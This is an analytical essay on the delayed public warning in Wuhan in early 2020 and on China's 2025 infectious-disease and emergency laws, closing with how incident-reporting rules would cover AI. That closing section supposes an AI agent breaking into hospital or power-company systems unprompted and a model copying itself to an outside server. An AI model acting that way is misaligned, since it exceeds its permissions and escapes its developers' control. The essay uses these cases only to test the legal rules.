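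Wuhan reported to Beijing faster than its critics often assume. The Congressional Research Service dates the city's report to 31 December, while Xu dates it to 30 December. Either way, the National Health Commission and the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) knew within four days of Zhang Jixian's report. The national commission sent a working group and experts to Wuhan on 31 December.

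### What officials knew and what the public heard

From then on, private and public accounts of the outbreak drew apart.

| Date | What officials and scientists knew or did | What the public heard | Evidence for the private side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January | National Health Commission restricts samples and publication | Wuhan has 44 cases | Press reports of a directive |
| 5 January | A Shanghai team sequences the virus and tells the authorities | Wuhan has 59 cases and no "clear evidence" of spread between people | The team's deposit in a scientific database |
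| 7 January | Xi raises control of the outbreak with the Politburo Standing Committee | State media cover the meeting without mentioning the outbreak | Xi's speech, which the Party released on 15 February |
| 13 January | A national official tells visiting experts that limited spread between people is possible | Wuhan has no new cases | A visitor's later account |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission gives provinces a grim assessment | WHO relays a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence of spread between people | A leaked memo, though the commission confirms the meeting |
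| 15 January | China CDC activates its highest internal response | A China CDC official calls the risk of sustained spread low | A leaked notice |
| 20 January | Experts brief the State Council in the morning | Zhong Nanshan, who leads the experts, confirms spread between people that evening | Public record |

Wuhan's published case count closely followed the political calendar. The health commission issued no updates while the city's people's congress met from 6 to 10 January. On 11 January, the only day between that meeting and the provincial congress, the commission cut the total from 59 to 41 and announced the first death. It reported no new infections while the provincial congress met in Wuhan from 12 to 17 January, then announced four after the session closed. The total reached 62 on 19 January and 198 a day later.

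The cut from 59 to 41 may have been an innocent change of definition. The higher figure counted patients with unexplained pneumonia, and the lower one counted those whose illness doctors attributed to the new virus once laboratories could test for it. But that change cannot explain why the total then stayed the same for five days. A later rise of 136 in one day also reflects how officials were counting more than how fast people were falling ill. According to the Associated Press, the national authorities eased the criteria for confirming cases only after Thailand found a case on 13 January, so the earlier criteria had probably excluded patients who had the disease.

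There is less evidence about the handling of samples. On 1 January, Hubei's health commission reportedly ordered genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those they had. Two days later, the National Health Commission reportedly told laboratories to hand over their samples or destroy them, and told institutions not to publish anything about the disease. Both orders could have been meant for safety, because China's infectious disease law already restricted the handling of dangerous samples, but safety is a poor reason to ban publishing.

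State laboratories were slow to share the virus's genetic sequence. The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced the virus on 2 January. China CDC did so on 3 January according to a paper by its own experts, or on 7 January according to the official timeline. Zhang Yongzhen's Shanghai team posted the first public sequence on 11 January, without waiting for the state laboratories. Shanghai's health commission closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day and gave no reason.

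### The teleconference of 14 January

Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials on 14 January. According to a leaked memo, he called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS and said it was likely to become a major public health event. The memo warned that clustered cases suggested possible spread between people and that Lunar New Year travel made the risk high. It also told every locality to prepare for a pandemic.

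An anonymous medical source gave the Associated Press the memo, and two other people familiar with the teleconference confirmed its contents. The commission published a notice about the meeting in February that left out the key details, and later said it had called the meeting because of the Thai case and the holiday. The commission has therefore acknowledged the meeting, but the evidence for Ma's words is the leaked memo and the two people who corroborated it.

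Officials acted on the warning without making it public. China CDC set up 14 working groups, and the commission sent provinces 63 pages of instructions, marked "internal", on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff. The memo also directed Hubei to check temperatures at airports and stations and to reduce large gatherings. But on 18 January, more than 40,000 households in a Wuhan neighbourhood held their annual New Year banquet.

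The documents do not explain the silence. Ma stressed social stability before the national political meetings in March, and Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted to wait and see. The memo was also meant to convey instructions from Xi, the premier and a vice-premier, but it does not record them, so it is unclear whether Ma was free to warn the public himself.

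### From the announcement to the lockdown

Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his role in fighting SARS, reached Wuhan with five other experts on the evening of 18 January. They heard a briefing from the city, visited a hospital and the local disease control centre, and flew to Beijing at 5 p.m. the next day. They briefed the State Council on the morning of 20 January. That evening Zhong confirmed in public that the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical staff. Xi's instruction to prioritise people's lives and health appeared soon afterwards.

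On the same day, the National Health Commission made the disease notifiable by law, which made compulsory isolation and the sealing of affected areas possible. Wuhan set up a command body under its mayor, Zhou Xianwang. At 2 a.m. on 23 January, the body ordered public transport to stop at 10 a.m. and told residents not to leave the city. Zhou later estimated that 5 million people had left before the restrictions began, many of them for the holiday.

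Hubei raised its public health response to level I on 24 January, a day after sealing off Wuhan. Zhejiang, Guangdong and Hunan had raised theirs on 23 January, although they had far fewer cases. The delay probably made little practical difference, since Hubei was already using much stronger measures than most level I responses involve.

### Li Wenliang and the price of speaking

Li Wenliang, a 33-year-old eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private group of former classmates on 30 December that there were seven confirmed SARS cases from the market. He attached a laboratory report that Ai Fen, who ran the hospital's emergency department, had already sent to colleagues. The patient had a dangerous coronavirus, which the report misidentified as SARS.

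Ai had also told her hospital's public health and infectious disease departments. A senior hospital official rebuked her on 2 January and told her not to discuss the cases with anyone, even her husband. She obeyed and later said she regretted it.

Wuhan police had announced on 1 January that they had "dealt with" eight people for spreading rumours, and national television repeated the news. Press accounts often say that all eight were doctors and that Li was one of them, but the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether he was. He did not sign his letter of reprimand until 3 January, so his case may have been separate.

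In the letter, the police accused Li of making a false statement that had severely disturbed social order. The provision they relied on covers people who intentionally disturb public order by spreading rumours. Li had passed on a colleague's laboratory result to other doctors, so the police would have struggled to show intent. According to *Li Wenliang* (2020), an obituary in The Lancet, he had to agree to stop "illegal activities" or face punishment. He entered hospital with symptoms on 12 January and died on 7 February.

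Central institutions soon distanced themselves from the police. On 28 January the Supreme People's Court suggested that the public might have been better off believing the "rumours" and wearing masks. The National Supervisory Commission, the highest supervisory organ, sent a team to Wuhan. On 19 March the team concluded that the summons was "not appropriate" and that the police had not followed proper procedure (Cui, 2020, *Li Wenliang police summons 'not appropriate', special investigation says*). Within hours the police apologised and withdrew the letter (Sixth Tone, 2020, *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower*).

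*Reclaiming Doctor Li* (China Media Project, 2020) translates a passage in which the investigators also credited Li with drawing attention to the epidemic and helping to control it. They did not endorse a general right to issue such warnings. The penalties were light. Taiwan News reports that a deputy police chief received a demerit and the officer who reprimanded Li received an admonition. Global News reports that many people online thought the outcome too weak, and that the investigators objected to "anti-establishment" labels for Li such as "hero".

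His case matters to the chronology mainly because of its effect on other doctors. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the punishments had intimidated "an entire profession". Nobody can count the reports that doctors withheld out of fear, but the police announcement came at the start of the two and a half weeks in which official case numbers barely changed.

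### Why the direct reporting system failed

After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals send case reports directly to the national disease control network. The health ministry also promised to start publishing information on notifiable diseases in 2004 and to issue health warnings when necessary, according to China Daily's *China to publicize epidemic reports from 2004* (2003). A local office should no longer have been able to hide an outbreak from Beijing by withholding a paper report.

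The 2004 law, available in English in the National Health Commission's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment* (2019), supported this design. Article 30 required hospitals to report sudden outbreaks of unknown cause as well as known diseases, so a doctor did not need a diagnosis before reporting. Article 33 required a local health department that received such news to tell its own government, the health department above it and the national health department at the same time.

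Concealment was also illegal. Article 37 banned it for anyone with a duty to report, and the health ministry's 2006 reporting rules banned telling others to conceal, delay or falsify a report. Much later, the revised Emergency Response Law extended the second ban from disease to emergencies in general.

In practice, medical staff reported the first cases the older way, through local authorities. Zhang Jixian told her superiors, her hospital told the district, and three days later the city asked hospitals for figures by email. The second notice of 30 December told hospitals to report to district disease control centres and the city's health commission. Local bodies that collect reports this way can also decide which ones to pass on.

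Internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press show that China CDC registered no cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January, while hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere. The reporters could not establish whether local officials had failed to report the cases or national officials had failed to record them, so it is unclear how to divide much of the blame between them.

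Several things could have kept cases out of the system even if nobody had ordered them hidden. The disease did not become notifiable in its own right until 20 January, so until then doctors had to recognise unusual pneumonias among the many ordinary ones of a Wuhan winter. Narrow criteria would have excluded some patients. Doctors who had seen the police announcement on television might have preferred to leave the decision to a superior. Article 30 kept reporting under the "principle of territorial control", which gave local offices a reason to check cases before passing them on.

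### Two laws on who may warn

Once Beijing knew, somebody still had to tell the public. Two statutes gave different answers about who that should be.

| | Emergency Response Law, 2007 text | Infectious disease law, 2004 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues warnings | Local governments from county level up, within the limits of their power (Article 43) | The national health department and provincial governments (Article 19) |
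| Who publishes outbreak information | The government leading the response (Article 53) | The national health department, which may authorise provincial health departments (Article 38) |
| When to warn | When an incident is imminent or has become more likely | When forecasts of an outbreak or its spread justify it |

Like the current Article 64, the NPC Standing Committee's 2007 emergency law made the local power to issue warnings subject to other laws and State Council rules, though it did not say in general that the disease law took priority. A cautious lawyer would conclude that the disease law was one of those other laws, and that it left Wuhan no power to issue warnings about an epidemic. On that reading, the two laws did not conflict.

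A bolder lawyer could reply that Article 19 requires the national health department and the provinces to issue warnings but does not forbid cities from doing so. The emergency law's duty to warn expressly covered public health incidents. The usual rules for choosing between statutes would not have settled the argument, because they favour the disease law as the more specific statute and the emergency law as the newer one.

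Deciding which law was newer was also complicated. The version of the disease law in force in January 2020, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Prevention and Treatment* (2013), dated from an amendment made six years after the emergency law. That amendment was part of a package covering twelve laws, so it is weak evidence that legislators meant to settle who could warn the public. The NPC Standing Committee revised the disease law again in April 2025.

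Article 38 is harder to bypass than Article 19. In the National Health Commission's translation, the national department is responsible for announcing information once a disease "breaks out and prevails". It may authorise provincial health departments to announce information about their own areas, but the article does not mention cities. Under Article 20, local governments likewise take preventive measures after they receive a warning from the central or provincial government. A city official reading these articles would conclude that his job was to wait for a warning.

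Neither article justified withholding information from doctors. Article 34 required local health departments to pass outbreak information to hospitals in their area without delay, and hospitals to inform the staff concerned immediately. It did not require them to seek authorisation first. Wuhan's notices of 30 December partly met this duty. The rebuke of Ai Fen and the reprimand of Li Wenliang worked against it, since both had been giving colleagues information they needed to protect themselves.

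### The mayor's defence

Zhou Xianwang admitted on national television on 27 January that Wuhan had not disclosed information in time, but said that the law governed what could be released about an infectious disease. "As a local government, we can only disclose information after being authorized," he said, according to China Daily's *Wuhan mayor says will resign if it helps control outbreak*.

He had a good argument about case numbers and the course of the outbreak, because Article 38 gave him no independent right to publish them. If anything, he understated his case, since authorisation under it would have gone to Hubei's health department and not to his city.

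His argument is weaker on warnings. The emergency law arguably let Wuhan issue an alert, and the city could have cancelled a banquet or advised people to wear masks without publishing case numbers. *Influence of Strategic Crisis Communication on Public Perceptions during Public Health Crises*, which summarises the government's own history, reports that after the notice of 31 December the public received advice to avoid crowds and badly ventilated places. Officials evidently did not think the law prevented all precautionary advice.

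The city's health commission had also published figures on 31 December and on 3, 5 and 11 January. The public record does not show who cleared these notices. Someone above the city may have authorised them, and may have approved their reassuring wording too. But if the commission published them without authorisation, the law had not stopped it from speaking. It is therefore unclear how far the mayor was justified in blaming higher authorities.

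Zhou had explained the delay differently a few days earlier. In an interview on 22 January, he said the banquet went ahead because officials had judged that person-to-person spread was limited. The South China Morning Post's *Wuhan mayor under pressure to resign over response to coronavirus outbreak* also quotes him as saying that people had only now realised how dangerous the disease was. Both explanations could be true, but an official who thinks a disease is mild has little reason to seek permission to warn of it, and Zhou did not say that he had asked for permission and been refused.

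The mayor's defence does not excuse Hubei's provincial government either. Its leaders worked in the same city as he did, and Article 19 gave the province its own duty to warn, which it could carry out without using the emergency law.

### Four explanations against the dates

Local concealment best explains what went wrong in the first half of January. City police punished people for talking about the outbreak, a city hospital silenced the head of its emergency department, and the city reported no new cases during two political meetings. The Party removed the leaders of Hubei's health commission on 11 February and the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan on 13 February. The removals show that the central leadership held local leaders responsible, but it would also have had a motive to blame them if it had failures of its own to explain.

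Wuhan had alerted the national authorities by 31 December, and national experts were in the city from the start. Concealment cannot explain why Beijing was silent after it knew. The experts may have seen too little because local officials hid infected medical staff from them, or they may have seen enough but lacked permission to speak. Zhong's team got its answer in under a day in Wuhan, which suggests that earlier visitors lacked either the same access or the same freedom to report what they saw.

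From 14 to 20 January, the central government was mainly responsible for the delay. By then the head of the National Health Commission was telling provinces to prepare for a pandemic, and Article 19 required his commission to issue timely warnings. Xi later said, probably to show that he had acted promptly, that he had "raised a demand" for prevention and control on 7 January. By that account, he had taken up the matter 13 days before the public was warned.

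Some experts defend the central government. Ray Yip, who founded the China office of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told the Associated Press that officials had done the right thing even if they had not said the right thing, and that 20 January was not an unreasonable date for a national alarm. An epidemiologist in Hong Kong pointed out that premature alarms damage health officials' credibility. These are fair points about a single week in which officials were preparing hospitals, but they are less persuasive because officials also gave the public false reassurance. On 15 January, a China CDC official said on television that the risk of sustained spread was low, the same day the agency put him in charge of planning for its highest-level response.

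That official may have believed what he said. Scientists did not yet know how easily the virus spread, and some of the clearest evidence came late. One patient who had surgery on 7 January developed symptoms four days later and infected 14 medical workers. Wuhan's health commission did admit in a statement posted on 15 January that it could not rule out limited spread between people.

Uncertainty therefore explains much of the cautious wording, especially in the first days, but it does not explain why the authorities punished doctors or reported no new cases for two weeks. Under Article 43 of the emergency law, a warning required only an increased likelihood of an incident, and a family of three with the same unexplained pneumonia had already provided some evidence of that on 27 December.

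Of the four explanations, legal design explains the timing least well. The law did not change between 19 January and 21 January, when the National Health Commission began to publish daily case numbers, but the attitude of national leaders did. Still, the two statutes made waiting easier to defend at every level. The city government could say that warnings were the responsibility of the province or the central government, and the central government could say that it depended on local reports. A clearer law would have removed the mayor's excuse, though he might have stayed silent anyway.

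The government's official history, the State Council Information Office's June 2020 white paper *Fighting COVID-19*, labels the period from 27 December to 19 January "Swift Response". Herlevi (2020), in *Fighting the Battle for the Pandemic Narrative*, reads the document as an attempt to control the story of the state's role. The label fits the four days in which news travelled from a hospital to Beijing, but not the three weeks that residents then spent without a clear warning.

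### What earlier action might have changed

More than 3,000 people caught the virus during almost a week of public silence before 20 January, according to internal documents and expert estimates that the Associated Press used. Wuhan's official case total that day was 198. The agency also cites a modelling paper which found that a public warning one week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds if people had kept their distance, worn masks and limited travel.

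If acting a week sooner cuts cases by two-thirds, the epidemic must have been tripling every week, or doubling about every four and a half days. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a warning on 14 January instead of 20 January would have cut cases by about 61 per cent (1 − 3^(−6/7)). A warning on 30 December, three weeks before 20 January, would have cut them by about 96 per cent (1 − 1/27).

These are upper estimates because they assume steady growth and that people would have obeyed an early warning as fully as the later one. On 14 January the public knew of 41 cases and one death, so many would have travelled home for the holiday anyway. The assumption is much less realistic for 30 December, when no government would have sealed a city of 11 million over a few dozen patients. A mid-January warning would also have come too late for people who had already caught the virus.

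Earlier action might have helped hospitals out of proportion to the number of cases it prevented, because a ward that can cope with 1,000 patients may collapse under 2,500. Zuo-Feng Zhang, an epidemiologist in Los Angeles, thought that acting six days earlier might have kept Wuhan's medical system from collapsing. Some useful steps, such as reducing large gatherings, were also far cheaper than a lockdown. Hubei already had an instruction to reduce them when 40,000 households attended a banquet on 18 January.

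## The Wuhan events under the laws of 2024 and 2025

A city in Wuhan's position could now warn residents about a new disease and publish its own case numbers without first asking permission. These powers come from two laws that the legislature passed in 2025. The revised infectious disease law took effect on 1 September, and the new Public Health Emergency Response Law took effect on 1 November.

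### Which law applies first

The NPC Standing Committee's health emergency law covers sudden major epidemics, clusters of unexplained illness, mass poisonings and other serious threats to public health. Under Article 2, officials must follow the infectious disease law wherever it has "special provisions" (专门规定) on responding to a major epidemic. Otherwise they follow the health emergency law, and they turn to the general Emergency Response Law only when neither health law covers the issue.

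Cao Yanlin (曹艳林), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, recalls that in early 2020 local governments had trouble deciding whether to apply the general law or the disease law. He considers the new arrangement, in which special laws take precedence over the general one, very helpful.

Under the NPC Standing Committee's 2025 text of the disease law, the rules on health emergencies govern public warnings (Article 53) and setting up command bodies and activating a response (Article 9). An official facing a new pneumonia would therefore use the disease law for reporting, case figures and isolation, and the health emergency law for the warning and the chain of command.

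The disease law and the health emergency law still overlap on major epidemics. In the *April 2025* issue of his newsletter, Changhao (2025) noted that the disease law treats only some major epidemics as public health emergencies, whereas the draft health emergency law seemed to include them all. He hoped the next draft would resolve this. The final definition covers major epidemics that arise suddenly and need emergency measures, so it can be read as covering only some of them. But Article 2 does not specify who decides when an epidemic has become an emergency.

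### A doctor sees an unexplained cluster

Zhang Jixian's report of a family with the same pneumonia went through her hospital to the district. Today Article 45 of the disease law would require her and the hospital to report a new or unexplained infectious disease online within two hours. Even if she doubted that it was infectious, Article 30 of the health emergency law would set the same deadline for reporting anything that was, or might become, a public health emergency. She would not have to identify the cause first.

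The old disease law already required hospitals to report outbreaks of unknown cause. The new law makes that duty clearer and puts the two-hour limit and the online route in the statute itself. Article 30 also gives testing laboratories two hours to report to the local disease control centre. During the Wuhan outbreak, the genomics company that found a coronavirus in a patient telephoned the hospital.

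A doctor who raises a false alarm has more protection than before. Under Article 51 of the disease law and Article 32 of the health emergency law, people and organisations that make a report are not legally liable if investigators find no outbreak or emergency. Neither article requires the reporter to prove good faith, though deliberately inventing an outbreak remains punishable. Article 51 also provides for rewards for promptly finding and reporting new or unexplained diseases. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the authorities set up a reward scheme for the first people to report major outbreaks.

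This protection would have done little for Li Wenliang, who sent his warning to former classmates. It covers reports made under Article 31 of the health emergency law to the local government, the relevant departments or a disease control centre. Article 59 allows a fine of up to 1,000 yuan for an individual who deliberately fabricates or spreads false information. Li's main defence would be that he had no such intent, but a similar requirement of intent did not protect him in 2020.

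Ai Fen's position would be somewhat stronger. Both health laws forbid interfering with a report, and a hospital that does so can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. In serious cases, the authorities can suspend the managers responsible from practice for six months to a year, or revoke their licences. But her hospital silenced her after she had reported internally, so it could argue that it was controlling gossip, not blocking a report. The immunity covers only legal liability, so it would not stop a hospital from rebuking a doctor or passing her over for promotion.

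### The report reaches Beijing

Disease control centres are technical bodies, and disease control bureaus are the government offices that oversee them. Since 2021 the bureaus have had a national counterpart, the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration, which belongs to the National Health Commission.

Under Article 49 of the disease law, a centre that receives a report of a new or unexplained infectious disease has two hours to verify it and to inform the local health department, the disease control bureau and the centre above. The bureau must then immediately inform its own government, the health and disease control authorities one level up, and those in Beijing. If Zhang Jixian and the local centre each used their full two hours, the bureau would have to alert Beijing about four hours after she recognised the cluster, and it would not need the mayor's approval to do so.

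In 2019 it took three or four days, and the director of China CDC did not hear through the official system at all. Yang reports that the director learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December. Article 49 restates the duty to inform Beijing directly, which was already in the old disease law. The deadline for checking a report makes the centre's duty clearer.

Faster reporting would have removed only a small part of the delay, though, because Beijing knew of the outbreak for about 20 of the 24 days between Zhang Jixian's report and the public confirmation on 20 January.

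The local centre can still stop a report if it decides there is no outbreak. Article 10 puts the national administration in charge of the professional work of centres at every level, which is a stronger link than the "guidance" that higher departments usually give. But Article 45 keeps reporting under territorial management, and Article 82 makes local governments pay for disease control in their areas, so the director of a local centre still depends on local leaders for money.

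### The city decides whether to warn

Under Article 35 of the health emergency law, a disease control centre that thinks a warning is needed proposes it to the health department and the disease control bureau, which must immediately consult experts. If the department and bureau agree, they must immediately report to their government, which decides whether to issue the warning. Any government from the county level up can issue one. It must inform the government above it at the same time, and can skip a level when reporting if necessary, but Article 35 does not require it to ask for approval.

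This is a real transfer of power, because a mayor can no longer cite the old disease law, which expressly named only national and provincial authorities, as a reason to wait. But Article 53 of the new disease law refers to "authority and procedures" in other laws, administrative regulations and State Council rules, so the State Council could add an approval step. A local rule such as Chongqing's, which requires central approval for some red alerts, should not be enough on its own to impose one.

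But the health emergency law imposes a weaker duty to warn than the general law. Article 64 of the general law, in the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 text, requires local governments to issue an alert once an incident becomes more likely. Under Article 35 of the health emergency law, a government need only "promptly decide whether" (及时决定是否) to issue one. Because the health law takes precedence, a mayor could meet his duty by promptly deciding not to issue an alert. He would risk discipline under Article 56 only if his failure to warn had broken the law and caused the harm to spread.

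The deadlines also become vaguer as the decision moves up towards the government. The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration's trial rules of July 2025 give a centre two hours to propose a warning once it rates a risk as high, but the government has no deadline in hours.

The same rules set out what should happen at lower levels of risk.

| Risk rating | What follows |
|---|---|
| Very low | Routine monitoring |
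| Low | The centre publishes a health risk notice |
| Medium | The centre publishes a notice, and the bureau may send an internal alert to hospitals and other departments |
| High | The centre proposes a public warning to the bureau within two hours |

The centre can publish a health risk notice without going to the mayor, although the notice does not start a warning period. The notice can describe the symptoms and advise people how to protect themselves. In January 2020, Wuhan's centre could have used one to recommend masks while officials were still arguing about how the virus spread.

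The medium level looks more like the confidential teleconference of 14 January 2020. Before sending an internal alert, the bureau must weigh the effects on medical services, the economy and society. Hospitals could therefore wait for information while officials considered how it would affect business. The rules improve on the 2020 response by requiring a public notice alongside the alert. They also ban the unauthorised release of warnings, so a doctor could not lawfully issue one in the centre's place.

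### Who may publish the figures

Article 57 of the disease law requires disease control bureaus from the county level up to publish the name of a disease, how far it has spread, and the numbers of confirmed, suspected and fatal cases in their area. They must do this promptly during an outbreak. The old Article 38 did not give cities this role. When a disease spreads across provincial boundaries, the national administration must publish the same information.

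Under the statute, Wuhan's bureau could therefore publish its own case numbers today without approval. This is the second real transfer of power, and it removes the stronger part of the mayor's defence. Article 40 of the health emergency law separately requires governments to publish developments and explain their measures.

Beijing can still narrow local governments' freedom to publish outbreak information. Article 57 lets the national administration set detailed rules for publishing outbreak data. In a national response, the overall plan also transfers responsibility for releasing information to central bodies. The plan ranks below the statute, but few mayors would invoke that in a dispute with the Central Propaganda Department.

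Letting cities publish their own figures could also repeat the problem of January 2020, when Wuhan's reported case count did not change during two political meetings. A city could publish misleading figures, which its superiors would have to find and correct.

### Controls, command and Beijing's decisions

The disease law puts plague and cholera in Class A, which allows the strictest controls, including compulsory isolation. In 2020 Wuhan had to wait for the national authorities to extend those controls to the new virus. Article 65 now lets a county or city use Class A measures against a new or unexplained disease if it judges them truly necessary, but it must tell the government above it at the same time. This also transfers power to local governments. However, the higher government must immediately change or cancel any measures it considers inappropriate, so a mayor who acts early risks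 a public reversal.

Article 63 similarly lets local governments restrict gatherings and close schools and businesses during a major epidemic. According to Changhao, they previously needed approval to do so. Article 36 of the health emergency law lets them limit gatherings even earlier, once they have issued a warning, even if the warning is below orange or red. Wuhan could have used this power to cancel the banquet for 40,000 households on 18 January.

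The central government still makes decisions with national effects. Under Article 4 of the disease law, the national administration proposes treating an unexplained disease as Class A across the country, and the National Health Commission takes the proposal to the State Council. Under Article 66, only the State Council can seal off large and medium-sized cities. The commission must therefore persuade the State Council, and no article sets a deadline for the State Council to decide.

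The commission had its own duty to warn during the silence that followed the teleconference of 14 January 2020. Under the new laws, governments decide whether to issue a warning, so the commission would have to propose one to the State Council. The new wording may be slightly worse than the old for this part of the delay, although China CDC could publish a health risk notice.

The rule on taking over command is also weaker. If a county cannot control an ordinary emergency, the general law requires a higher government to lead the response. Article 13 of the health emergency law requires the higher government only to provide support, and to take unified leadership "when necessary" (必要时). Under that rule, Hubei could lawfully have left an overwhelmed Wuhan in charge for longer.

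### The changes compared

| Decision | Who acts now | Time limit | Protection for the reporter | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the cluster | Doctor and hospital (disease law, Article 45; health emergency law, Article 30) | Two hours | No liability for a false alarm | Clearer duty |
| Verify the report | Disease control centre (disease law, Article 49) | Two hours, including the report upward | The same, and a ban on interference | Clearer duty |
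| Tell Beijing | Disease control bureau (disease law, Article 49) | Immediately | The same | Restatement |
| Assess the need for a warning | Health department and bureau, with experts (health emergency law, Article 35) | Immediately | None specific to this step | Clearer duty |
| Warn the public | County government or above (health emergency law, Article 35) | Promptly | None for officials who issue a mistaken warning | Transfer of power |
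| Publish case figures | Disease control bureau (disease law, Article 57) | Promptly | None specific to this step | Transfer of power |
| Use Class A measures early | County government or above (disease law, Article 65) | None | None specific to this step | Transfer of power, which superiors can reverse |
| Seal off a large city | State Council (disease law, Article 66) | None | Not applicable | Restatement |

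### Would Wuhan have warned sooner?

The drafters believed they were repairing faults that Covid-19 had revealed. In an explanation printed in the NPC Standing Committee's gazette, Wang Hesheng, who headed the national disease control administration, told legislators in October 2023 that the epidemic had exposed weaknesses in monitoring, warning, treatment and emergency supplies. *China's revised infectious diseases law* (Zhang, Li and van den Dool, 2025) calls the revision a step towards stronger pandemic preparedness.

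Cao Yanlin argues that the confidentiality rule in the general law lets people report official failures without fear. Article 98 of the disease law has a similar rule, with rewards for complaints that prove true. A nurse who knew that her hospital was hiding cases could use it. But if only a few people knew, keeping her name secret would not hide who had complained.

Yang gives a qualified yes to his own question. He expects the new laws and monitoring systems to make it harder for a warning sign to go unnoticed outside one hospital or city. Rules issued in December 2025 require hospitals to track fever-clinic visits and unexplained illness as well as confirmed cases, and the authorities also want data on online drug sales. If an official persuaded one doctor to keep quiet, the official would still have to explain any sudden rise in the other figures.

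But Yang also thinks that local leaders still have reasons to limit the political damage from bad news before they contain the disease. China's preparations also looked good before the Wuhan outbreak. In spring 2019 the head of China CDC was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, and in July the National Health Commission rehearsed its response to an imported novel coronavirus. Such an exercise can test whether staff know how to file a report, but it can hardly test whether they would file one that embarrassed local leaders.

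Penalties also depend on superiors. Under Article 56 of the health emergency law, officials who conceal an emergency face discipline even if no harm follows. Article 100 of the disease law is milder, reserving discipline for serious cases, and it takes precedence in a major epidemic if it counts as a special provision. A mayor might then face a stricter rule for hiding a mass poisoning than for hiding an epidemic. Under either law, the government above him starts the disciplinary process, and it may also have wanted the emergency hidden.

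The new laws would probably have brought the first report to Beijing several days earlier and given Wuhan clear authority to warn. The mayor could then have warned residents in the first days of January. But the laws would also have let a mayor who wanted to avoid disrupting the people's congress ask for more expert advice and then promptly decide that no warning was needed.

An outbreak of an unfamiliar disease at a politically awkward time would be a real test of the new laws. Yang's April 2026 assessment describes no such case, so he bases his forecast on the laws' design and on how officials behaved in the past. A flare-up of a known disease such as dengue would test the laws much less, because doctors can identify it quickly and officials have less reason to fear announcing it. The most useful evidence would be the times of the first online report, the centre's proposal and the public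 warning. If the proposal followed the report within hours but the warning came weeks later, the reporting rules would have worked but the decision to warn the public would have come too late.

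## The rules that would apply to an AI incident

In China, the binding reporting deadlines most likely to apply to an AI incident cover only cybersecurity incidents, so an engineer who sees an AI system behaving dangerously must first decide what kind of incident it is. By contrast, a doctor who sees an unexplained pneumonia must report it online within two hours, whether or not she knows the cause.

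### "AI security" in the overall plan

Xinhua's text of the overall plan mentions AI once, in section 3.2.1, which requires local authorities and departments to monitor a long list of subjects ending with "AI security" (人工智能安全). Because 安全 means both safety and security, the phrase can cover both malfunctions of AI systems and attacks on them.

AI incidents are not a new category of disaster. Section 1.3, which sets out the types of incident, puts cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents under accident disasters and does not mention AI. Section 2.1 gives the CAC the job of coordinating the response to the same three types and does not mention AI either. AI is on the monitoring list, but so are objects in space and the movement of people, which are not types of disaster. They are on the list because changes in them can be early signs of an incident.

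The entry is still useful to officials because a department that collects signs of danger from AI systems can cite the plan when it proposes a warning or asks for a monitoring budget.

In April 2025, two months after the plan appeared, Xi Jinping called for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response for AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, describes later technical guidance as part of an effort to carry out his call. But the call does not by itself create a duty to report incidents or a power to issue warnings, so companies and officials have to look for both in rules written for other purposes.

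Officials could treat an AI incident as an accident disaster without amending the plan, because the list in section 1.3 begins with "mainly includes" (主要包括) and ends with "and so on" (等). More often, they would probably classify it by the harm it did. If somebody used a model to help spread a disease, it would be a public health incident, and the National Health Commission would coordinate. If AI-generated rumours set off a run on a bank, it would be a social safety incident, and the general law doesn't require a public alert for those. If an AI agent broke into a power company's computers, it would be a cybersecurity incident for the CAC.

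Classifying incidents by harm works once the harm is visible, but works badly when a developer has lost control of a system and nobody knows what the system will do next, because there may not be any visible harm yet.

### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

Most AI incidents that officials hear about early would probably reach them as cybersecurity incidents. The main rules for reporting such incidents are the national measures (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法) that the CAC published in September 2025, which took effect on 1 November.

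The CAC explained the definition in its published answers to reporters. The cause can be human action, a cyberattack, a vulnerability, a defect or failure in hardware or software, or force majeure. The event must harm a network or information system, or the data and business applications in it, and must also have a negative effect on the state, society or the economy.

An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers and disrupts treatment meets all three conditions. This is true whether a criminal directed the agent or it acted unprompted, because the definition covers software failures as well as attacks. The measures probably do not apply to a model that gives someone workable instructions for making a poison, because the harm, though it may be far worse, is not to a network.

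A near miss is harder to classify. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy before it does anything. The company could argue that no harm occurred. Officials could reply that the copying amounted to a theft of data, since a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) are data, but neither argument is certain to hold.

The general law is broader here, because Article 60 also requires reports of abnormal signs that an emergency may occur. An engineer who read it literally would report the copied model to the local government or the department concerned. But the article sets no deadline in hours and does not describe abnormal signs in an AI system, so a cautious manager could easily conclude that it did not apply.

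### How the CAC grades an incident

An annex to the measures sets numerical thresholds for three of the four grades. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) lists them in English, and the most relevant are these:

| Measure | Especially major | Major | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure stops working entirely | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | 24 hours | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
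| People who lose transport, utilities or similar services | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct losses (yuan) | 100 million | 20 million | 5 million |

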